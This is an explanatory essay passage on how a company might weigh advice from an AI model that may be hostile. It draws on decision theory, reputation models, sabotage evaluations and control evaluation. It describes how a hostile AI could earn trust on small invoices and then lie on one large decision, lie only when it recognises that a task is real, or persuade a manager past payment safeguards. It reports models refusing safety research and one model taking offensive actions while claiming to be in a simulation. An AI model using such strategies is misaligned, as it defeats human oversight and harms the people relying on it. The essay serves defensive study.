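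In his dissertation, also called *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain explains why people correct too little. They would need to know how strongly the conflict affects this particular adviser, and they can't learn that from the disclosure. In *COI disclosure not a surefire remedy*, a news report on the study, Moore similarly says that a patient might guess that an outside relationship influences the doctor, but not how much. People also find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. In an earlier study that he describes, people added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number and then guessed the year in which Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe. Those with higher numbers tended to guess later years, although the numbers were obviously irrelevant. A manager who reads that a disputed bill is "probably worth 48,000 euros" is likely to start from that figure even with a warning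 beside it.

Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013), in *The Burden of Disclosure*, found a case in which disclosure made people follow advice that they trusted less. In their first experiment, 240 members of the public in Pittsburgh worked in pairs, each with an adviser and a chooser. The chooser picked one of two lotteries after reading the prizes and the adviser's recommendation. In a pilot study, 98 percent of people preferred lottery A. In 93 of the pairs, the adviser could win a prize only if the chooser took lottery B.

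When these advisers kept quiet about their interest, 42 percent of choosers took the worse lottery, compared with 76 percent when the advisers disclosed it. Advisers who disclosed recommended the worse lottery somewhat more often, but this doesn't explain the result, because the share of choosers who followed that recommendation also rose, from 53 to 81 percent. Disclosure made choosers trust the advice less, as intended, but it also made them uncomfortable about refusing, because they now knew that refusing would deprive the adviser in front of them of a prize.

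This pressure probably matters less with software, since few managers would approve an invoice as a favour to the assistant. Sah and colleagues found in later experiments that the pressure fell when the disclosure came from an outside source, when people could decide in private and when they could change their minds afterwards. A company could easily meet these conditions by giving the warning itself and letting the manager withdraw an approval before the payment goes out. The tendency to discount advice too little is more likely to carry over to AI, because it doesn't depend on sympathy for the adviser.

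Some laboratory studies have found that disclosure helps. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Nobody can give a manager such a clear warning about an AI model whose goals are unknown. The company could honestly say only that the assistant might be wrong, hijacked or pursuing goals of its own, and that this applies equally to every invoice. Jones and colleagues gave a similar warning to participants who talked to an adviser, telling them that it might not always be correct and that they should think critically. The researchers had no comparison group without the warning, so it may have helped a little. But in the second experiment, 89 percent of participants read the warning and then followed an assistant that had been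 wrong every time.

### Decisions that offer little feedback

None of these experiments compared feedback directly with a warning, but together they suggest that a company should put more effort into promptly telling its manager how past recommendations turned out than into warning labels. Feedback shows how often the assistant has been wrong and on what kind of invoice, whereas a manager who has only a warning must guess how much to discount each recommendation.

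People get much less feedback on advice in ordinary work than in a laboratory. Jones and colleagues point out that the results of financial or career advice may take a long time to appear, that a business decision can fail for reasons unrelated to the advice, and that some questions never get a definite answer. Their participants learned the truth within minutes, from a source they had no reason to doubt. Nobody yet knows how well people learn about an AI adviser from the late and partial evidence most people get.

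A further problem with payments is that usually only one kind of mistake produces a complaint. If the manager refuses a genuine invoice on the assistant's advice, the supplier will soon ask for the money, but a fraudster who gets paid has no reason to get in touch. The manager then hears mostly about invoices that the company should have paid, and could reasonably conclude that the assistant is too strict.

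The company can create some of the missing feedback itself. Each week an employee could pick thirty paid invoices at random, ask the warehouse whether the goods arrived, and give the manager the results. These checks would soon reveal an assistant that was often wrong, like the unhelpful one in the experiments. They would probably miss one that gave a single bad recommendation a year, and the clean results might lead the manager to trust that assistant more.

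Some decisions cannot produce this kind of feedback. If the company settles a disputed consultancy bill for 30,000 euros on the assistant's advice, it will never learn what a court would have awarded. In such cases, the manager has to estimate how likely the assistant is to be on the company's side and decide how far to follow it on that basis.

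## How far to follow an adviser that may be hostile

Suppose the manager thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the assistant is on the company's side. Following every recommendation would let a hostile assistant do a lot of damage, but ignoring them all would waste advice that is probably good. Economists and computer scientists have worked out rules for partly following such an adviser, and in simple cases the rules give exact figures.

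### The trust region

Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, study a decision maker whose adviser is honest with probability α and otherwise does as much harm as it can. The alignment probability, α, is the decision maker's probability that the adviser is on their side. The adviser reports a belief, such as "the company will lose this dispute with probability 0.8", and the decision maker may also have private evidence. A decision rule fixes in advance what to do for each possible report and each possible piece of private evidence. The value of a rule is

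α × (expected payoff if the adviser is honest) + (1 − α) × (lowest expected payoff that a hostile adviser could cause).

The best rule maximizes this sum. The second term covers the worst possible behaviour, so the manager doesn't need a theory of what a misaligned assistant wants.

Suppose the company is disputing a consultancy bill of 100,000 euros. It will owe either all of it or nothing, and the manager initially thinks these outcomes equally likely. Suppose the assistant can predict the outcome with certainty, and that a hostile assistant always reports the opposite. A report that the company will lose is then true with probability α, the probability that the assistant is honest. At α = 0.9, the manager should treat the report as a 90 percent chance of losing, however confident it sounds. At α = 0.5, the report is useless. At α = 0.3, the manager could gain by believing the opposite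 of every report, so a hostile assistant would do better to report the true outcome about 29 percent of the time. Half of all reports would then be true, which would make them useless to the manager.

Dworczak and Smolin prove that one half is the threshold for true-or-false questions in general. If α is one half or less, a cautious manager can do no better than ignore the adviser. If α is above one half, the adviser is worth consulting as long as any information helps with the decision.

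Their main theorem shows that every optimal rule for using the advice is equivalent to one with a trust region, a set of reported beliefs that the manager takes at face value. If the report is inside the region, the manager combines it with any private evidence by Bayes' rule and acts on the result. If the report is outside, the manager replaces it with the nearest belief on the region's edge. The distance from a report *m* to a belief *m*′ is the loss the manager would expect from acting on *m*′ if *m* were correct. For a true-or-false question, the trust region is an interval around the manager's prior belief, and it widens as α rises.

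### A worked example

An honest assistant will rarely be certain how a dispute will end. Suppose its probability that the company will lose is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The manager has no other evidence and must decide what share of the 100,000 euros to set aside. The penalty for a mistake is the square of the gap between the share set aside and the share the company turns out to owe, so the best share to set aside is the probability of losing.

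By symmetry, the trust region runs from some lower limit *l* to 1 − *l*. A hostile assistant sends a low report when the company will probably lose and a high one when it will probably win. Dworczak and Smolin's condition for the lower limit is that, averaged over all the reports at or below *l*, the true probability of losing is exactly *l*:

[α*l*²/2 + 3(1 − α)/8] ÷ [α*l* + (1 − α)/2] = *l*.

The terms with α come from honest low reports and the terms with 1 − α from hostile ones. The equation simplifies to

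4α*l*² + 4(1 − α)*l* − 3(1 − α) = 0.

The table gives the solution for several values of α. Dworczak and Smolin do not calculate these figures, but the regions follow from their conditions and agree with a formula they give for a related symmetric case. The last two columns show the expected loss if a hostile assistant gives the most harmful advice it can. Ignoring the assistant always gives a loss of 0.25, and an assistant certain to be honest would reduce it to 0.167.

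| α | Trust region | Cost with the trust region | Cost of believing every report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.247 | 0.400 |
| 0.75 | 0.36 to 0.64 | 0.233 | 0.313 |
| 0.9 | 0.24 to 0.76 | 0.203 | 0.225 |
| 0.99 | 0.08 to 0.92 | 0.172 | 0.173 |

At α = 0.9, if the assistant reports a 0.95 probability that the company will lose, the manager should set aside 76,000 euros instead of 95,000. A report of 0.6 is inside the trust region, so the manager sets aside 60,000. Believing every report is worse than ignoring the assistant if α is below about 0.86. Using the trust region is never worse than ignoring the assistant, but at α = 0.6 it is only about 1 percent better.

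### Why the rule discounts extreme reports most

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies with similar disputes and similar assistants, 900 of the assistants are honest and 100 are hostile. If every manager believed every report, the hostile assistants would always claim near-certainty, because that does the most damage. About 50 of them would report a probability above 0.95 that the company will lose, in disputes where the true probability averaged only 0.25. Only about 45 of the honest assistants would make such a report. More than half of these reports would therefore be lies, and the companies that received them would lose only about 59 percent of the time.

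Once the managers cap their response at 0.76, a hostile assistant gains nothing by claiming 0.99 instead of 0.80. About 215 honest assistants report a probability above 0.76, along with the same 50 hostile ones, and the true probability across all 265 disputes averages 0.76. If the hostile assistants spread their lies over that range in the right proportions, 0.76 is the correct belief after each such report. Dworczak and Smolin prove that, when there are finitely many possible reports and pieces of private evidence, some optimal rule always has this property. The managers therefore don't need to bind themselves in advance to discount extreme reports, because discounting them is the best response when they arrive.

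The trust region also depends on the stakes, shifting towards beliefs at which new information changes the decision least. If setting aside too little were several times as costly as setting aside too much, the manager would already set aside a large sum unless the company was very likely to win. A high report would then barely change the sum, so the manager could safely accept higher reports.

Dworczak and Smolin illustrate the rule with a program that estimates the probability that a scan shows cancer. Doctors would use moderate estimates unchanged and treat a near-certain one as strong evidence that still needs a further test or a second reading. Software could apply the limits before anyone sees the estimate, so that an extreme one never becomes the doctor's starting point.

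### More possible answers and fewer possible actions

An adviser can be useful at a much lower alignment probability (α) if the question has many possible answers. Suppose one of ten suppliers is overcharging, the manager has no idea which, and the company can audit only one. An honest assistant knows the culprit and names it. If α is 0.2, auditing the supplier that the assistant names will find the culprit at least 20 percent of the time, whatever a hostile assistant does, compared with 10 percent for a random choice. A hostile assistant can cancel out the honest reports when there are two suppliers by naming the innocent one, but with ten it has to spread its lies over nine innocent suppliers and can make the reports worthless only if α is 0.1 or less.

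Dworczak and Smolin call this threshold the minimal viable alignment. With *N* possible states of the world, it is always between 1/*N* and 1/2, depending on what the adviser knows. It equals 1/*N* when the adviser can receive *N* different signals, none of which is a mixture of the others, as in the supplier example. But they also describe a symmetric case in which the threshold is 1/2 however many states there are. A low threshold means only that the advice has some value, and an audit that fails 80 percent of the time may still not be worth paying for.

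Having few possible actions makes it harder to benefit from a doubtful adviser. On most invoices the manager can only pay or refuse. If the manager has no private evidence, the best rule is then to follow all of the advice or none of it, except in borderline cases. Let *G* be the total benefit of paying the invoices that the company should pay, and *L* the total loss from paying the ones it should refuse. A manager who follows all the advice gains *G* if the assistant is honest and loses *L* if it is hostile, because a hostile assistant recommends exactly the wrong invoices. The expected result is α*G* − (1 − α)*L*. A manager who ignores the assistant can refuse everything and get 0, or pay everything and get *G* − *L*. Following the advice beats both when

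α > max(*G*, *L*) ÷ (*G* + *L*).

The threshold is never below 0.5. If paying good invoices is worth 20,000 euros a month and paying bad ones would cost 30,000, it is 0.6. If the bad invoices would cost 180,000, it rises to 0.9, because a hostile assistant could do far more harm than an honest one could do good. If they would cost only 1,000, it is about 0.95, because the manager could pay every invoice and lose little.

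Private evidence makes partial trust possible again. A manager who sometimes has strong reasons to pay or refuse, and sometimes none, can let the assistant's advice decide the matter only when the other evidence is weak. Dworczak and Smolin show that when such evidence varies enough, the trust region widens gradually, as it does in the example of the disputed bill. In their model, the manager should never share this evidence with the assistant, because a hostile assistant could use it to choose better lies.

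### Limiting what the adviser sees

A company can also limit the damage from bad advice by restricting the information the adviser receives. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2025) analyses this approach for a hospital that uses an AI system to decide which patients should receive a risky treatment. The hospital knows from past records what share of patients benefit. It chooses which further facts about the patients to reveal, and the AI reports how those facts relate to the need for treatment. The hospital can check that the report agrees with its records, but not whether the reported relationship is true.

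In the paper's opening example, 40 percent of patients need the treatment. The hospital scores 1 for treating someone who needs it, −1 for treating someone who doesn't, and 0 for leaving a patient untreated. Without the AI, the hospital does best by treating nobody, which scores 0. The AI then reveals a fact that divides the patients into groups of 40 and 60 percent. In the best case, the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment and the AI says so, so the hospital treats only that group and averages 0.4 per patient.

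In the worst case, the smaller group again contains exactly the patients who need treatment, but the AI reports that none of them need it and that two thirds of the larger group do. Two thirds of 60 percent is 40 percent, so the lie matches the hospital's records. The hospital treats the whole larger group, none of whom need it, and scores −0.6.

The hospital can limit the damage by revealing only a fact that picks out a small group. Suppose the records show that 25 percent of patients need treatment, and the revealed fact separates 1 percent of patients from the other 99 percent. To get the larger group treated, the AI would have to claim that at least half of that group needs treatment, which is 49.5 percent of all patients and contradicts the records. The AI can therefore cause wrong treatment for at most 1 percent of patients. But it can also help at most 1 percent, so the restriction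 reduces the potential benefit as much as the potential harm.

This limit depends on how many patients need treatment. If half of them needed it, the AI could persuade the hospital to treat either 1 percent or 99 percent of patients without contradicting the records. Fudenberg and Liang find that the trade-off gets worse when the share who need treatment is between one third and two thirds. When the share is 40 percent, the hospital has an intermediate option: it can reveal a fact that picks out just under 20 percent of patients. The best score is then about 0.2 and the worst about −0.2. Compared with this option, the 40/60 split raises the best score by 0.2 but lowers the worst by 0.4. If the hospital weighs the two cases by the probability that the AI is aligned, it should use the 40/60 split when that probability is above two thirds, the smaller group when it is between one half and two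 thirds, and no AI when it is below one half.

In the payments example, past audits might show that 5 percent of invoices are faulty. The company could tell the assistant only whether each invoice gives a new bank account, as perhaps 1 percent do. A hostile assistant could then make the manager refuse at most that 1 percent. This works only if the assistant never sees the invoices themselves, but much of its value comes from reading them. The approach therefore suits a system that analyses a table of selected facts better than one that reads whole documents.

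### Guarantees without an alignment probability

Computer scientists have developed rules that need no estimate of α. They measure a rule by its consistency, which is its worst result when the advice is correct, and its robustness, which is its worst result when an enemy chooses the advice. *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, uses these terms.

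The standard example is the ski rental problem, in which a skier must choose between renting and buying without knowing how long the season will last. A company faces the same problem with a document scanner that costs 100 euros a month to rent or 1,000 euros to buy, so the purchase price is *B* = 10 months' rent. If the company knew how long it would need the scanner, it would buy at once for ten months or more and rent for any shorter period. A rule is judged by the ratio of what the company pays to what it would have paid with this knowledge. Without any advice, the best fixed plan is to rent for nine months and buy at the start of the tenth, which never costs more than 1.9 times the ideal.

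Now the assistant predicts whether the company will need the scanner for at least ten months. A company that believes a false prediction of a short need could keep renting for years, and the ratio would grow without limit. *Online Computation with Untrusted Advice* (Angelopoulos, Dürr and colleagues, 2019) proposes a safer rule. If the assistant predicts a short need, the company rents for nine months and buys in the tenth anyway. If it predicts a long need, the company buys in month *k*, choosing a smaller *k* the more it trusts the assistant. The worst ratio is 1 + (*k* − 1)/*B* with correct advice and 1 + (*B* − 1)/*k* with hostile advice.

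| Month of purchase after a prediction of long need | Worst ratio, correct advice | Worst ratio, hostile advice |
|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| *k* = 5 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| *k* = 10 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

With *k* = 5, the company rents for four months and then buys the scanner, so it pays the equivalent of 14 months' rent. If it needs the scanner for years, buying at the start would have cost 10 months' rent, so the ratio is 1.4. If the prediction was a lie and the need ends in the fifth month, renting throughout would have cost 5 months' rent, so the ratio is 2.8. With *k* = 10, the company buys in the tenth month whatever the assistant predicts, so the advice has no effect.

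Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that no fixed plan offers a better trade-off, however detailed the advice is. To keep the ratio at 1 + (*k* − 1)/*B* when the advice is correct and the need is long, the company must buy by month *k*. An enemy can give the same advice and make the need end in the month of purchase, which makes the ratio at least 1 + (*B* − 1)/*k*. Plans that choose the purchase month at random can do better on average. *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality* (2026) shows that a trade-off remains when the adviser gives a probability for every possible length of need and nobody knows how good those probabilities are.

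A little caution can give a lot of protection. Increasing *k* from 1 to 2 raises the ratio with correct advice from 1 to 1.1 and lowers the ratio with hostile advice from 10 to 5.5. Angelopoulos and colleagues found something similar for packing items into as few boxes as possible. When they allowed the ratio with correct advice to rise from 1.5 to 1.55, the guaranteed ratio with hostile advice fell from 6 to 5.1.

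These guarantees don't determine which *k* to choose, so an estimate of α becomes useful again. If the company weights the two ratios by 0.9 and 0.1, the best choice is *k* = 3, with ratios of 1.2 and 4. If it weights them equally, no choice of *k* does better than ignoring the assistant.

### When the alignment probability is uncertain

The trust region requires a value for α, and nobody can measure α for a current AI model. In the example of the disputed bill, overestimating α does more harm than underestimating it. If the manager uses the region for α = 0.9 when α is really 0.99, the worst-case loss rises from 0.172 to 0.178. If the manager uses the region for α = 0.99 when α is really 0.6, the loss is 0.354, much worse than the 0.25 from ignoring the assistant.

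The manager needs only a lower bound on α. For any fixed rule, a higher α can only improve the worst-case result, because an honest adviser is never worse than a hostile one. A manager who is confident that α is at least 0.9 can use the region for 0.9 and will do at least as well as the table shows. If that confidence is misplaced, the rule still beats ignoring the assistant as long as α is above about 0.73. A lower bound of one half or less would rule out relying on the assistant for any true-or-false question, and some people would not set a higher bound for a new model.

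The manager must also know how often an honest assistant would be sure of its answer. At α = 0.9, the trust region is 0.24 to 0.76 if an honest assistant's beliefs are spread evenly, but 0.1 to 0.9 if it always knows the answer. An assistant's record on similar questions could show which assumption is closer to the truth, but only if it was honest when it answered them.

Another difficulty is that language models give much of their advice in prose rather than as probabilities. A manager who converts "The consultants' case looks strong" into a probability may already have accepted the assistant's view of the dispute. Zhao and colleagues found no general guarantee that carries over to a language model's free-form text. A company can ask for a number and apply the limits to it, but the accompanying explanation can still influence the manager.

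### When the adviser makes many recommendations

These models mostly concern a single decision, in which a hostile adviser has no reason to hold back. In the pay-or-refuse model, it recommends paying every bad invoice and refusing every good one. A company would notice that within days, so a hostile adviser with time to plan would lie only rarely.

This makes it dangerous to estimate α from the share of recommendations that turned out to be right. An assistant that was right about 399 invoices out of 400 would score 0.9975, and the manager's trust region for the disputed bill would run from about 0.04 to 0.96. One false report could then lead the company to set aside 4,000 euros when it will owe 100,000. Some of the research that Zhao and colleagues survey assumes that each piece of advice is correct with a known minimum probability, independently of the rest. That is reasonable for a sensor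 with random faults, but a compromised adviser can choose when to be wrong, so α must be the probability that it is honest about this particular decision, with this much at stake. How far a good record can raise that probability is a separate problem, and Fudenberg and Liang leave repeated dealings with an AI to future work.

### When the adviser is only partly misaligned

Assuming that an adviser is either honest or as harmful as possible is useful for caution, but many real advisers are in between. A financial adviser may charge high fees and still leave the client better off. Preparing for pure hostility would lead people to reject such advisers too often.

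Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study an AI system that wants nearly what its user wants. In their model the AI knows the right action, a number equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, but prefers an action that is higher by some bias, *b*. The user doesn't know *b* exactly and sets an upper limit on what the AI may do. As long as the bias can't be too large, the best limit is

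1 − √(average bias² + variance of the bias).

The AI in this model acts for itself, but a manager who approves every proposal up to a fixed sum is in the same position. Suppose the right payment for a bill is somewhere between 0 and 100,000 euros, and the assistant is biased toward overpaying by either 5,000 or 35,000, with equal probability. In units of 100,000 euros, the average bias is 0.2 and its standard deviation is 0.15, so the manager should approve proposals up to 75,000 euros. The expected loss, again measured as squared error, is then 0.038, compared with 0.063 for approving everything and 0.083 for paying 50,000 every time without asking the assistant. Even approving everything this biased assistant proposes is better than not using it, whereas believing every report from a possibly hostile one was often worse than ignoring it. The manager also needs to guard only against high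 proposals, because the direction of the bias is known.

Bergemann and colleagues also show that the manager gains nothing by asking the assistant how biased it is and setting the limit accordingly. If every version of the assistant can claim any bias, the more biased versions will claim whatever gets them a looser limit.

Even partial misalignment can make advice nearly useless. In Crawford and Sobel's classic economic model, the starting point for *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), an adviser with somewhat different preferences can convey only coarse information, such as whether a number is low or high. This is the reverse of a trust region, where the manager can use moderate reports in full detail. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) analyses an AI that knows the answers to a list of yes-or-no questions and wants its user to answer "yes" as often as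 possible, while the user wants to answer correctly. If the AI reveals whatever best serves its own goal, the user gets at most one and a half times as many answers right as by guessing from prior knowledge alone. An adviser may therefore withhold most of what it knows even if it has no wish to harm anyone.

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, ask when it makes sense for a manager to hand decisions to an agent that may be misaligned. They distinguish delegating every possible decision from delegating decisions of a particular kind. Delegating everything requires conditions that few people could meet with a colleague, let alone an AI model. Even if the agent shares the manager's values, the manager must be willing to defer to all of its expectations, so that on learning that the agent expects some quantity to be at least *t*,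 the manager expects at least *t* as well. If their values may differ, the manager must also be prepared to agree with the agent's preference between any two actions after learning exactly what it believes and wants.

Delegating one kind of decision requires much less. Herrmann and colleagues compare the expected cost of the agent's mistakes with that of the manager's own. A mistake is accepting something harmful or rejecting something beneficial, and each is weighted by its size and by how likely the decision is to arise. Suppose a manager's mistakes on invoices cost 12,000 euros a month. The assistant's honest mistakes would cost 3,000, and its favouritism towards one supplier would cost another 4,000. The company should delegate the invoices, because 7,000 is less than 12,000. It should not let the same assistant choose the supplier for a three-year contract, where favouritism could outweigh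 any gain in accuracy.

The comparison also depends on the agent's reach, meaning the options and problems it has access to. In an example from Herrmann and colleagues, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values and decide which boxes to open, each of which contains a gain or a loss. Alice can open three boxes. Bob can open the same three and two more that always pay out, so Alice does better by delegating to him, even if he charges a moderate fee. They point out that delegation could make sense even if Bob tried to minimise Alice's payoff, as long as his worst option was better for her than her own best one. A company can sometimes arrange something like this by choosing the options itself. For example, an assistant that may only choose between two couriers, both cheaper than the company's current one, can't leave the company worse off on price. Reach can also make delegation more dangerous,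 because an agent with access to better options often has access to worse ones too.

The company still has to estimate how accurate the assistant is and what its goals are. Herrmann and colleagues suggest that the company could delegate to it repeatedly and learn from the results. In their preliminary simulations, a standard learning method usually settled on the right choice. They add that this becomes less practical as the stakes rise, since a company could recover from a few badly handled invoices while it learns, but perhaps not from a single lost lawsuit.

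## Track records, tests and control evaluation

A good track record is evidence that an adviser is honest only if a hostile adviser would probably have done worse. But a hostile assistant that hopes to mislead the company about a disputed bill of 100,000 euros has good reason to be right about the small invoices that come first, to earn the company's trust.

### Why a hostile adviser tells the truth

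The economist Joel Sobel studied this problem in *A Theory of Credibility* (1985). In his model, a decision maker consults the same adviser repeatedly and learns after each decision whether the advice was true. The adviser is either a friend, who always tells the truth, or an enemy, who wants the opposite of what the decision maker wants. A single lie reveals the enemy, so the enemy must choose carefully when to lie. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) describes such an enemy as telling the truth to invest in a reputation, which it later exploits by lying.

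Suppose a hostile assistant will advise on ten invoices of 100 euros and then on the disputed bill of 100,000 euros. It could gain 100 euros by lying about the first invoice, but the manager would find out and stop listening before the assistant could lie about the bill. It does better to advise accurately on all ten invoices, which helps the company a little, and then lie about the bill. When all the decisions are about the same size, a hostile assistant has less reason to wait, because each accurate recommendation helps the company and no larger decision is coming. It will tend to lie sooner, so an accurate record is better evidence of honesty.

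Morris describes a version of the model by Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque in which even a friend is sometimes misinformed. An enemy's lie can then pass for an honest mistake, so the enemy may keep enough of its reputation to lie again.

### What ten accurate reports prove

Under Bayes' rule, the manager updates the odds that the assistant is honest by multiplying them by the probability that an honest assistant would produce the record and dividing by the probability that a hostile one would. Suppose the manager starts out 90 percent sure that the assistant is honest, or odds of 9 to 1, and an honest assistant is always right about small invoices. If a hostile assistant would also always be right about them, both probabilities are 1, and the odds stay at 9 to 1 however many accurate reports the manager receives.

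Accurate reports on small invoices raise the odds that the assistant is honest if a hostile assistant would sometimes misreport them, for instance because it is impatient or misjudges which invoices the company will check. If a hostile assistant misreports 5 percent of small invoices, its chance of giving ten accurate reports in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or roughly 60 percent. Ten accurate reports then raise the odds of honesty to about 15 to 1, a probability of 94 percent. If it misreports one invoice in five, they raise the probability to almost 99 percent.

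A manager who wants to go from 90 to 99 percent confidence that an assistant is not hostile needs 239 reports that somebody has checked and found accurate, if a hostile assistant would misreport one invoice in a hundred. If it would misreport one in a thousand, the manager needs about 2,400. An employee who checks thirty invoices a week would take eight weeks to reach 239 and more than a year and a half to reach 2,400.

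The manager can't learn the slip rate from the record, because a spotless record fits both an honest assistant and a hostile one that never slips. Accurate advice on large decisions is better evidence of honesty, since a hostile assistant would give up a real opportunity to do harm each time, but most companies make few large decisions. A good record may also make the manager easier to deceive, as it did in the experiments with feedback.

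### When an honest adviser protects its reputation

Morris shows that judging advisers by their advice can also distort what honest ones recommend. In his model, an honest adviser wants what the decision maker wants, while a biased one always pushes in the same direction. Suppose the manager thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the assistant is honest, but suspects it may favour payment, perhaps because it is biased towards suppliers. Genuine and false bills are equally common, and an honest assistant can tell which is which 90 percent of the time.

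If the assistant recommends refusing a bill, the manager can be sure it isn't biased towards payment, and puts the chance that the bill is genuine at 10 percent. If the assistant recommends paying, the manager puts that chance at 77 percent rather than 90, because a biased assistant would also have recommended paying.

Recommending payment hurts the assistant's reputation even when the recommendation is correct. If the bill is genuine, the probability that the assistant is honest falls from 80 to 78 percent, because a biased assistant recommends paying every genuine bill, while an honest one wrongly recommends refusing one in ten. If the bill turns out to be false, the probability falls to 29 percent. Recommending refusal raises it to 100 percent, whether or not the bill was genuine. These figures assume that an honest assistant always reports what it believes, but Morris proves that each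 change has the same direction whenever the advice is at all informative.

An honest assistant therefore has a reason to recommend refusing a bill that it believes is genuine, even if it cares about its reputation only because it wants the manager to heed its good advice later. A manager who understands this will learn less from each recommendation to refuse. If later decisions matter enough compared with the present one, the assistant's advice conveys no information.

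In Morris's model, keeping track of an adviser's recommendations leads a biased adviser to restrain itself and may help the decision maker discover the bias. However, it may also lead an honest adviser to stop being frank. Morris finds that any of these effects can be the largest. An AI model might also stop being frank, even without reasoning about its reputation. If developers trained it on ratings from people who suspected it of favouring payment, the ratings could directly reward advice against payment.

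### Raising the stakes gradually

A company might start the assistant on small decisions and give it larger ones as its record grows. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) analyses such an arrangement, although in its model the adviser is known to be well-meaning and the person receiving the advice may be biased. A biased person behaves well early on to keep receiving good information for the larger decisions later. When the possible conflict of interest is large, both sides do best by starting with small stakes and increasing them. The larger the conflict, the smaller the stakes are at first and the faster they grow.

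The same reasoning suggests that a hostile assistant would behave well while the stakes are rising, because it would gain more by waiting for a larger decision. When the largest decision arrives, it no longer has that reason to behave. Atakan and colleagues want to keep the two sides communicating, whereas a company with a hostile assistant would rather expose it early.

Raising the stakes more slowly might lead a hostile assistant to lie while they are still low. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance each month that the company replaces the assistant with another model, and a hostile assistant can lie only once before the manager stops listening. If the stakes double every month, waiting one month is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 times as much as lying now, so the assistant waits. If they rise by 10 percent a month, waiting is worth only 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88 times as much, so it lies at once, about a small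 invoice.

This works only if the stakes rise by less than 25 percent a month. Going from 100 to 100,000 euros would then take at least 31 months, and an assistant would have about one chance in a thousand of lasting that long. The method also fails if the assistant expects a large decision to arise before the stakes have risen that far, as might happen with a lawsuit. Rising stakes also make later decisions more important than the present one, which is when Morris's honest adviser has most reason to distort its advice.

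### Tests that look like real work

A company can test an AI on invented decisions instead of waiting for real ones. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen make a theoretical case for this in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (2024). They assume that the AI cannot tell a test from the real task and does not remember earlier rounds. Many language models nearly meet the second condition, because they start each conversation with no memory of previous ones.

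Suppose the company gives the assistant nine invented disputes, followed by the real one if it passes them all. A hostile assistant that cannot tell them apart has to lie with the same probability, *p*, every time. It succeeds only if it is honest in all nine tests and then lies about the real bill, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)⁹*p*. This probability is highest at *p* = 1/10, where it is 3.9 percent. At that rate of lying, the assistant fails at least one test 61 percent of the time, and when it passes them all, it lies about the real bill only one time in ten. With 99 tests, its best chance of success falls to 0.4 percent.

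This protection weakens if the assistant can sometimes be sure that a dispute is real. Suppose half of all real disputes contain some detail that never appears in a test. A hostile assistant that lies only when it sees that detail will pass every test and still succeed half the time. Recognising some of the tests helps it less. If it recognises five of the nine, the other four still limit its chance of success to about 8 percent.

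The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tried to build realistic tests of this kind. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models from 2025 would sabotage AI safety research: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company. Another language model played the user and supplied the results of the assistant's actions. Some tasks were close to giving advice, such as summarising experiments or choosing a system to monitor another model. In some scenarios, the research would change the tested model itself.

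Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage. An automated grader flagged a small share of the transcripts, but all the ones the researchers reviewed by hand were false alarms, mostly cases in which a model had a reasonable justification for a choice that wasn't the best. Without confirmed examples of sabotage, the researchers found it hard to tune the grader.

Two of the models, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5, often refused to help, for example with research on making a model less inclined to preserve itself. A refusal is safer than sabotage because the researcher knows about it. In some cases the models gave recommendations but declined to do the work, on the grounds that people should approve and oversee it. A model that does this can still influence the researchers through its advice.

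The researchers made the test environment realistic by copying the tools and message patterns of a real coding assistant. Given pairs of transcripts of ordinary tasks, one simulated and one from AISI's own work, the best model picked out the simulated one only 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models still told the sabotage scenarios apart from real work. They often pointed out that the situations were unusually sensitive, which better tools would not change. When it answered without reasoning first, the early Opus 4.5 mentioned unprompted in 12.7 percent of cases that it might be in a test. When it reasoned first, it did so in 17.1 percent. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were 26.5 and 36.3 percent.

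Souly and colleagues point out that a test can still be valid when its task looks suspicious, provided that real tasks of the same kind look equally suspicious. If handling any very large bill leads a model to reason that it may be in a test, handling a real one would too. But they could not rule out a model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident of not being caught, or in response to some other trigger. They also list sabotage of decisions among the risks they did not test.

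A model's statements about being tested can also be misleading. Anthropic investigated an incident in 2026 in which a model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Its actions were consistent with knowing that it was not in a simulation. When researchers edited the transcript to make the situation clearer, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. Training can weaken the evidence further. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to do well on alignment tests.

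### Assuming the worst

Control evaluation assumes that the model is hostile, so it doesn't require an estimate of how likely the model is to be aligned. A red team plays the part of the hostile model and doesn't need the model to reveal its goals, so it matters less if the model recognises a test. But a model that hid its abilities could still lead the red team to test the safeguards with attacks that are too weak.

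In the payments example, evaluators could use the assistant's permissions to try to send money to an unapproved account. The safeguard would pass this test if the payment service blocked every attempt. The evaluators could also write a persuasive recommendation and see whether the manager approved the payment. If they counted every approved payment as legitimate, the company could pass the evaluation even though the assistant could still steal money by persuading the manager.

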